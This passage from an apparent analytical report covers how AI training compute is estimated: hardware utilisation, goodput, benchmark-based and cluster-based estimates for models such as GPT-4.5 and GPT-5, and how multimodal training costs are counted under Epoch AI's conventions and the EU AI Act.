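The method of counting operations also varies. For an 8-billion-parameter model with inputs of 8,192 tokens, the same paper counts 57.9 billion operations per token including attention, but the figure would be 45.0 billion without it. Two developers with identical chips and identical speed could therefore report MFUs that differ by 29%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), the paper behind Nvidia's guide, argues for using readings from the chip's own counters instead. It reports that in practice these are less error-prone and exposed slowdowns that the training software's reports had missed.

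### Newer and smaller runs

The newest large run with full figures is Beam, from November 2026. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 21.9 days. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) was 21% at steady speed and 18% on average. Both percentages are relative to a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

Beam's 21% is about half of Llama 3's percentage, but its chips are much faster. Each did about 470 trillion useful operations per second, more than Meta got from an H100. A faster chip needs data sooner, and Beam does little arithmetic per token for its size, so memory and communication probably take a larger share of the time.

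Reflection recorded 103 recoveries during pretraining. After a typical failure, the job needed 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step and another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. Nineteen times, it crashed again before it was back to full speed. Goodput for the whole run was 77%, although fixes to the monitoring and recovery software raised it to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps.

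Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14% of peak speed over the elapsed time. Dividing Beam's operation count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by what 6,144 chips could have done at peak speed in 21.9 days gives 13%.

Longer inputs reduced MFU further. In a later phase of training, the median was 13.7% with inputs of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of that drop occurs because Reflection's count leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with input length.

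Small runs vary just as much, so cluster size alone is evidently a poor guide to utilisation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how filtering the training data affects a model's safety, reports 56% utilisation on 128 H100s. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median MFU of about 19–21% for further training of two small models on Turkish legal text, using up to 400 H100s.

| Run | Chips | MFU, 16-bit peak |
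|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 35% (calculated) |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 18% average, 21% steady |
| Mecellem | up to 400 H100s | 19–21% |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much lower MFU of about 11% across some 500,000 GPUs, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. The table omits this figure because it covers the whole fleet, including times when researchers are studying results and the chips have less to do. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, but also that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%.

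### How much error does an assumed MFU add?

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained at 30–50% of peak speed, the range Epoch AI treats as typical. Assuming 40% causes a modest error for runs in that range. The estimate will be a third too high if the true share is 30%, and a fifth too low if it is 50%.

The method would overestimate Beam's operation count by slightly more than a factor of three. With 6,144 chips, 21.9 days and an assumed utilisation of 40%, it would give 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The error is just outside the factor of three that Epoch AI allows when only utilisation is unknown. The estimate would also place Beam above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the operation count is only a third of that threshold. The assumed 40% is about twice Beam's MFU, and the rest of the error comes from treating every elapsed day as productive.

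Utilisation has not clearly improved over time. Epoch AI's analysis of what drives the growth of training compute had utilisation figures for only 22 models. Among these, utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 (no growth) to 1.2. Training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year. The utilisation trend is too weak to project. PaLM, Google's 2022 model, reached about 46% according to 黃. If utilisation had grown 10% a year from there, it would have reached 67% by 2026, more than three times Beam's steady figure.

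The 32–36% in the GPT-4 leak looks low for 2022 compared with PaLM's figure, but it probably includes time lost to failures, because it matches a calculation from the total length of the run. PaLM's figure describes speed during training. If GPT-4's chips were productive 80–90% of the time, their MFU while running was between 36% and 45%. GPT-4 was also a mixture of experts, if the leak is right, while PaLM was dense. DeepSeek had two more years of experience to draw on and a design that hid most of the communication, but it still reached only about 35% of the 16-bit peak.

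The leaked utilisation was therefore somewhat low but not suspicious. If 25,000 A100s had sustained PaLM's 46% for 95 days, they would have done 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third more than the leaked total.

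## How are the runs behind later closed models estimated, and how far do the estimates differ?

Researchers estimate the training compute of later closed models from the developer's data centre, its executives' statements about training costs, or the finished model's test scores, because no leak as detailed as GPT-4's has revealed these models' parameter and token counts. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, the estimate from test scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate from the data centre is two to nine times as high.

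### Data centres and stated costs

Analysts can use satellite images of a site's buildings and cooling equipment to estimate how much power it can use and how many chips it can hold. To estimate what GPT-4.5 cost, Epoch AI combined its own analysis of satellite images with another group's estimate for Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles of its estimates.

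Images can't show how many of the chips worked on a particular model, or for how long, so analysts also need press reports or company statements. xAI has been unusually open about its clusters. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on statements by the company and Elon Musk, the training time and the hardware available. Epoch's survey labels this estimate "high-precision", the best of three grades, although its accuracy depends partly on xAI's claims about its own hardware.

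Dividing a run's stated cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, even if the chip count and duration are unknown. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% MFU, one dollar buys about 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, the run took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Such remarks are vague, so estimates based on them span wide ranges. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet in similar terms, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same price and MFU, that would cost $15 million to $140 million.

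### Inferring compute from test scores

Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores when a developer has disclosed too little for the other methods. It collects scores for the model in question and for models whose training compute is known. The tests include MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each test, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates the known models' scores to their compute.

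Closed models from leading companies probably use compute more efficiently than Meta's Llama 3 family did. Epoch AI therefore fits its curves only to models that score at least as well for their compute as a curve through the Llama 3 models alone would predict. It then finds the compute at which each test's curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across all available tests as its estimate.

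To check the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error it lists is for DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴.

High scores make the method less reliable, because the curve flattens near the top. The simplest S-shaped curve, for a score s between 0 and 1 and training compute C, is:

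**s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log C − log C₀)))**

Here C₀ is the compute at which the score s reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for log C shows that an error in the score shifts the estimate of log C in proportion to 1 ÷ (s(1 − s)). A one-point error therefore shifts it nearly three times as far at a score of 90% as at 50%, and more than five times as far at 95%.

Better algorithms and data cause a different error. If developers need less compute each year to reach the same score, a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute used for newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is about a factor of three per year, with a range of two to six, so using calibration models that are a year out of date could triple the estimate. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

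Much of the progress comes from training data, which outsiders can't inspect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and their tests were fairly easy, so the figures may not apply to the largest models.

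Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also inflates the estimate, because the small model scores better than its own training compute would suggest. Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rules out distillation for that model, but few developers have made such statements.

The method fails most clearly for reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's. This is Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news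 report, sets OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI excludes reasoning models when it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. By this method, o3 would seem to have taken more compute than GPT-4.5, although o3's pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's.

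### GPT-4.5 as a test case

Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster and duration can be converted into operations with the H100's 16-bit peak and an assumed MFU of 40%:

40,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds = 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Cluster size and duration are unlikely to both be at the low end of their ranges, or both at the high end. If their errors are independent, the compute range narrows to about 1.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁶, with a middle value of 2.6 × 10²⁶. The middle value is about four times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's survey, which dates from mid-2025 and still listed that figure in late November 2026.

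The two figures differ because the survey's figure comes from test scores, a method that works poorly for GPT-4.5 because the model was probably larger than any used to fit the curves. The largest model in Epoch AI's accuracy check was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When Epoch AI left it out of the fit, the estimate for it was already a third too low. A fourfold error would be large for the method but still within its 90% interval.

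Some very large models also seem to perform worse than the curves would predict from their compute. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An estimate of Grok 4's training compute based on its scores would therefore be too low, and the same may be true of GPT-4.5.

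The lower figure requires the smallest cluster in Epoch AI's range to have run for the shortest time at an MFU of 21%. With the middle values for chips and days, it requires an MFU of about 10%. Reflection's Beam trained at 21%, so the first case is possible, but it needs three unlikely inputs at once.

Two weaker pieces of evidence also favour the higher range. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that GPT-4.5 may have taken ten times the compute of GPT-4o, based on a general remark by OpenAI about orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative cost of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour.

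GPT-4.5's published loss is 3% below GPT-4o's. That reduction would take 1.9 times the compute with the exponent of −0.05 from the 2020 scaling-law paper, but seven times with an exponent of −0.016. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, and nobody outside the company knows the right exponent for that data, so the losses don't establish how much more compute GPT-4.5 used.

Epoch AI had more evidence for the cluster figures than for its own FLOP figure, so it used the cluster figures to estimate OpenAI's spending. That seems the better choice. GPT-4.5 probably took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 5 to 25 times as much as GPT-4.

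### Other models from 2024 and 2025

These are the estimates for the best-known closed models of the period. Epoch AI assigned the grades, and the ungraded GPT-4.5 estimate comes from the calculation above.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Test scores | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Stated cost | Low-precision |
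| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Test scores | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁶ | Cluster and duration | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, duration and company statements | High-precision |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Spending and training methods | – |

Epoch AI's spending analysis uses a range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o. The estimate from test scores is in the upper part of that range.

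The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is the least well supported. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4 was larger still. From this it derived a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4, with the listed value near the top. Any error in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate would carry through to the Opus 4 estimate.

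Epoch AI concludes only that several other models were probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These include OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but gave no figure. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. The same increase from GPT-4 would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

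Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, although the estimate relies on limited data and varies by test.

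In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can match the result with $20 million and $2 million. The example illustrates the size of the saving, not GPT-5's actual cost. At $2 per H100-hour, $22 million would buy 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than was used to train GPT-4.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time. Post-training needs specially prepared tasks and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

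A smaller final run doesn't mean OpenAI used less compute overall. Its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the experiments behind GPT-5 probably cost more than those behind GPT-4.5.

### Where a training run begins and ends

Estimates of training compute can no longer safely ignore post-training, which made no difference when it took 1% of the compute. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training added 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. According to Reflection, reinforcement learning for Beam took about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used for pretraining.

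An estimate based on chips, days and a pretraining MFU would overstate the arithmetic in reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes attempts at a task and then trains on the useful ones. A token in a discarded attempt takes 2N operations, against 8N for a token in a kept attempt. The chips also spend much of the writing time waiting for data from memory.

If a large model writes synthetic training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from compute that does not appear in its own operation count. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Smaller models can also write training text for larger ones, and GPT-4.5's training data included the output of smaller models.

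Developers also build several releases on one pretrained model. DeepSeek made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by post-training DeepSeek-V3, so Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats the two as a single model. Counting only the new work in R1 would give a small compute figure for it, while including all of V3's training compute in both models' totals would count it twice.

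### What is known about the 2026 models

The most useful new figure comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning.

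Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than five times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They also took less than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a weaker model from 2025. Anthropic may have become that much more efficient in a year, or the estimate for Opus 4 may have been too high.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who often publishes compute estimates on the forum, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶ operations. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5. He had guessed the same number, in 8-bit arithmetic, for the smaller Opus 4 models, but lowered that guess after the announcement.

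Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, in a comment quoted in *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*. He based this on Anthropic's total compute, which is a poor guide to the size of any one run. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), the company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% MFU, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of that spending. Serving customers and running experiments could account for most of the rest.

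No public estimate with a stated method appears to exist for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's 2026 Gemini models or anything xAI has released since Grok 4. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this yet.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Larger runs would lower the loss, but so would better data and algorithms, and their effects can't be separated using the loss curve alone.

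### How GPT-4's run compares with the present

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five per year. Epoch AI estimates a factor of about five since 2020, with a range of four to six, and 4.2 over a slightly longer period in its analysis of the causes. In that analysis, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 per year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

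The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 23 times GPT-4's compute, or growth by a factor of 3.9 per year between the two releases. But Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate r, a run of length T is worth:

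**Effective compute ∝ T × e^(−rT)**

This is highest when T = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 per year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Together these give a factor of 4.05 per year, so r is 1.40 per year and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI also gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

At the current trend, the longest runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. After that, growth would have to come from more and faster chips. If both kept growing at the rates above, training compute would increase by a factor of about 2.4 per year. Developers could make up for the slower growth by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites.

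Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. The site could complete about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's run took. Its capacity is equivalent to about 70 clusters of 25,000 A100s, or about 550,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak.

Lee expected Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, to more than double these numbers by the end of 2026, which would mean at least 46 GPT-4-sized runs a month. For the end of 2027, Lee projects more than 225 a month at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* was describing Colossus 2, now owned by SpaceX, as the largest AI data centre in the world, but Epoch AI has not published a new count of runs.

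These counts are for many separate runs side by side. A single GPT-4 run on Colossus 2 would take longer than the 16 hours you get by dividing a month by 46. It would not spread efficiently over so many chips, because each pipeline would have too few micro-batches to stay busy.

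## What does end-to-end multimodal training mean, and which of its costs get counted?

End-to-end multimodal training, which developers also call native training, means training one network on several kinds of data (modalities) from the start. The usual alternative, late fusion, connects a finished language model to an encoder, a smaller network that turns images, sound or video into inputs for it. Both methods need similar amounts of computation per image. Their totals differ mainly because late fusion reuses earlier training, and estimators don't always count that training.

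### One image in three designs

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) divides each 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide.

In late fusion, the encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers that describes it. A small projection layer translates those lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the text. The developer usually starts with an encoder and a language model that are already trained, adds the projection layer, and continues training on images paired with text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach.

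The compute needed depends on which parts the developer freezes. A frozen language model takes four of the usual six operations per parameter, because the error has to pass back through it to reach the projection layer. A frozen encoder takes only two, because no parameters before it are being trained and it can skip the backward pass.

Native training on patches needs no encoder. A single layer converts the pixels of each patch into the language model's input format, and the language model learns to interpret them. No part of the model is pretrained, so training takes six operations per parameter per token.

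A third design turns images into discrete tokens. A separately trained network, the tokenizer, replaces each part of the image with the closest match from a fixed list of codes, much as Image GPT reduced each pixel to one of 512 colours. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a list of 131,072 image codes, the same size as the model's text vocabulary. The developers ran the tokenizer once, before training, so no encoder ran during training. They also started from a finished text model, so discrete tokens do not always mean native training.

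The table shows the compute needed to train on one such image if the language model has 280 billion active parameters, the leaked figure for GPT-4, and the encoder has an assumed 1 billion.

| Design | Ready-made parts | FLOP per image |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, only the projection layer trained | Encoder, language model | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Late fusion, encoder frozen | Encoder, language model | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ |
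| Late fusion, everything trained | Encoder, language model | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| The same, with patches merged four to one | Encoder, language model | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Native, patches | None | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Native, discrete tokens (256 per image) | Tokenizer | 4.3 × 10¹⁴, plus one pass through the tokenizer |

The encoder accounts for less than 1% of the compute in most rows because it is much smaller than the language model. The total depends mainly on how many tokens reach the language model. Shukor and colleagues note that late-fusion developers often reduce that number by merging neighbouring patches after the encoder. Native models have no encoder to do this, so high-resolution images require a lot of compute.

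### Models that generate images or sound

A model that only takes images as input learns to predict the text around them. To generate images, it must also learn to predict the image tokens. This barely changes the compute per token, because image tokens already take about 6N operations as inputs. They affect the text predictions, so training has to pass the error back through them. Generation also needs a decoder to turn the predicted tokens into pixels or sound.

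Some developers also add a second network for the output. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni has a "Thinker" that writes text and a "Talker" that produces audio tokens, according to *OmniVChat* (2026), a paper on audio-visual dialogue. The Talker's parameters and tokens need their own 6ND calculation.

In OpenAI's earlier voice system, one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as "trained end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", with one network for all inputs and outputs. GPT-4o accepts text, audio, images and video, and generates text, audio and images.

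### GPT-4's vision stage

GPT-4 used late fusion, if the leak is right. According to Thompson's copy of the thread, OpenAI wanted to train a vision model from scratch, but the approach "wasn't mature enough", so it started with text to reduce the risk. After the text run, it added a vision encoder and trained on about 2 trillion more tokens. The data included web screenshots, typeset formulas paired with their source code, and frames from YouTube videos with transcripts by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

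With 280 billion active parameters, the vision stage would have taken:

6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This extra compute is about 15% of the text run's and would bring the total to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the leaked price and the middle of the leaked MFU range, it would have cost about $9 million and taken 25,000 A100s 15 days.

The encoder would have added little compute. Even one with 10 billion parameters that processed all 2 trillion tokens would have needed 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, under 4% of the vision stage's FLOP.

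The leaked architecture makes the 15% less certain. According to the thread, it resembled Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, and used cross-attention. In this form of late fusion, the developer inserts new layers into the language model that read the encoder's output, instead of adding image patches to the text as extra tokens. Only text tokens then pass through the whole language model, so the calculation is too high if the 2 trillion tokens include image patches. If half of them were patches, the language model's share would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

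OpenAI may also have frozen the language model, as DeepMind did with Flamingo. At four operations per parameter, the stage would then have taken 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10% of the text run. But the inserted layers add parameters, and the leak doesn't include their number.

All these details come from one source. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* repeats the thread's description of the encoder, and Patel and Wong list "multi-modal vision adaptation" among the topics they cover for subscribers. A vision stage of 5–15% of the text run is a reasonable estimate, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the stage happened this way.

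### What "native" means in developers' own documents

OpenAI's description of GPT-4o doesn't rule out that the model was first trained on text alone. End-to-end training means using the model's errors to adjust the whole network, and a developer could do this with a network already trained on text. The system card doesn't give the parameter count, token count or order of training. The first outside testers, in March 2024, had a version that handled only audio and text, and image input was added in the next phase of testing. That may reflect the testing tool rather than how OpenAI trained the model.

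*Gemini* (2023) describes Google's first Gemini models as "multimodal from the beginning", but they received sound as features from the Universal Speech Model, a separate Google network. This would not count as native training under Shukor and colleagues' strict definition, which allows no pretrained encoder or language model.

Google still uses the term broadly. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal. The models have vision and audio encoders, except for the 12-billion-parameter version, which takes in raw image patches and audio directly, so an estimator can't tell from the label whether there is an encoder to count.

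The documents for larger models contain even less. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as natively multimodal. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to that card for the newer model's architecture.

The AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives these amounts:

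| Modality | Amount |
|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours |
| Video | More than 1 million hours |

Each is the top band on the official form and has no upper limit. Commentator Kieran Maynard points out that the top text band includes both GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

Another reason the hours of audio and video are hard to convert into compute is that OpenAI used some of this material only as transcripts, captions or other text. An hour of transcript takes far less compute to train on than an hour of sound. OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, which suggests that it was trained from scratch, but the company could still have trained it on text before adding images.

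The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades these summaries, gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab reports finding 80 summaries and lists 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini Omni, that appear to need one but have none.

### Late fusion or native training?

The main argument for late fusion is that a developer with a good language model can add vision for a fraction of what that model cost to train, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4. If the vision stage fails, the developer still has the language model and can try again, whereas a failed native run would waste the text training too.

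Supporters of native training argue that the parts of a late-fusion model are poorly matched. Wu and colleagues point out that the encoder and the language model learned from different data with different objectives, so each developed its internal representations independently. A native model can learn these representations jointly. Its developers also don't have to tune and scale two networks that may respond differently to more data.

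Shukor and colleagues, a team from Apple and Sorbonne University, tested whether the encoder itself gives late fusion an advantage. They trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on captioned images, documents that mix pictures with text, and plain text. Some had an encoder, and others took in patches directly, a design they call early fusion. They used the 6ND rule for early fusion and added the encoder's share for late fusion:

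**C = 6(NᵥDᵥ + ND)**

Here Nᵥ is the number of encoder parameters and Dᵥ is the number of image tokens the encoder processes. For the same compute, the two designs reached about the same loss, though early fusion did slightly better in smaller runs. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory.

The team then fine-tuned models of about 1.5 billion parameters, each pretrained on 300 billion tokens, to answer questions about images. Early fusion averaged 47.6% accuracy across five tests and late fusion 46.8%. A mixture-of-experts version of early fusion reached 48.2%. These differences are too small to justify choosing one design over another.

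In this comparison, the late-fusion models and their encoders were also trained from scratch. The comparison therefore shows that an encoder has no inherent advantage, but it doesn't show whether developers who already have a trained language model should discard it.

A second experiment comes closer to that question. Shukor and colleagues took DCLM-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters already trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens, and continued training it on the multimodal data. They compared it with a native model trained from scratch. The native model caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they estimate it may need up to 1 trillion to catch up on mixed documents and plain text.

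Which method uses fewer training tokens depends on whether you count the text training. A developer who already has DCLM-1B would save up to 1 trillion tokens by starting from it. A developer who has neither model would need more than 2 trillion text tokens before the multimodal training began, so native training would use less than half as many tokens in total. Shukor and colleagues conclude from this that native training could be more efficient.

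That conclusion is uncertain for a model of GPT-4's size. The experiment used small images, no sound, and a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's active parameters. Shukor and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to extremely large models.

Wu and colleagues found that native training on images improved spatial reasoning even on text-only questions. This is some evidence that joint training transfers knowledge between modalities. But they varied the proportion of image data and did not compare native training with late fusion, so a late-fusion model might have gained as much.

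### Which operations belong in the total?

A developer who downloads a finished encoder doesn't have to train it, but the new model still benefits from the compute someone else used to do so. Estimators have to decide whether to count that compute. They have to make the same decision about the language model that late fusion starts from and any models that generated captions or other training data.

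Epoch AI's main compute total for a model includes the pretraining of every ready-made model that forms part of it. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, and treats training as fine-tuning if the developers call it that or if it is clearly a distinct phase on a pretrained model. GPT-4's vision stage fits this description, so its 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not be in the main total. If OpenAI had instead mixed the same 2 trillion tokens into the original run, the main total would include them. The main total can therefore be lower for late fusion than for native training even when both use the same amount of compute.

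The European Commission uses a broader definition to decide whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It generally expects developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, generating private synthetic data and training any existing weights they incorporate. For models below the systemic-risk category, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

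Captions are a common kind of synthetic data in multimodal training. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes audio and video data captioned at several levels of detail, but doesn't identify who or what wrote the captions. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data for Gemma 4. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate data for GPT-6 Astra.

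Writing captions is cheap compared with a large training run. Suppose a model with 280 billion active parameters captions 1 billion images, processing 256 tokens and writing 150 for each. It needs only the forward pass:

2 × 280 × 10⁹ × 406 × 10⁹ = 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 1% of GPT-4's text training run. If the model wrote ten captions per image and the developer kept the best, the figure would rise to nearly 5%, because the Commission's rule counts discarded samples.

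The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, so the same captions would not count if the developer took them from a public dataset. It also excludes training larger models used for distillation and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers. Training a separate captioning model is probably excluded for similar reasons, although the guidelines do not mention that case.

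The two sets of rules give the following results for GPT-4. The encoder and caption figures are the assumptions used above, not leaked values.

| Item | FLOP | Epoch AI's main total | Commission's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pretraining | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | Included | Included |
| Vision stage | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Recorded separately | Included |
| Encoder pretraining | 1.2 × 10²³ | Included | Included |
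| Writing private captions | 2.3 × 10²³ | No stated rule | Included |
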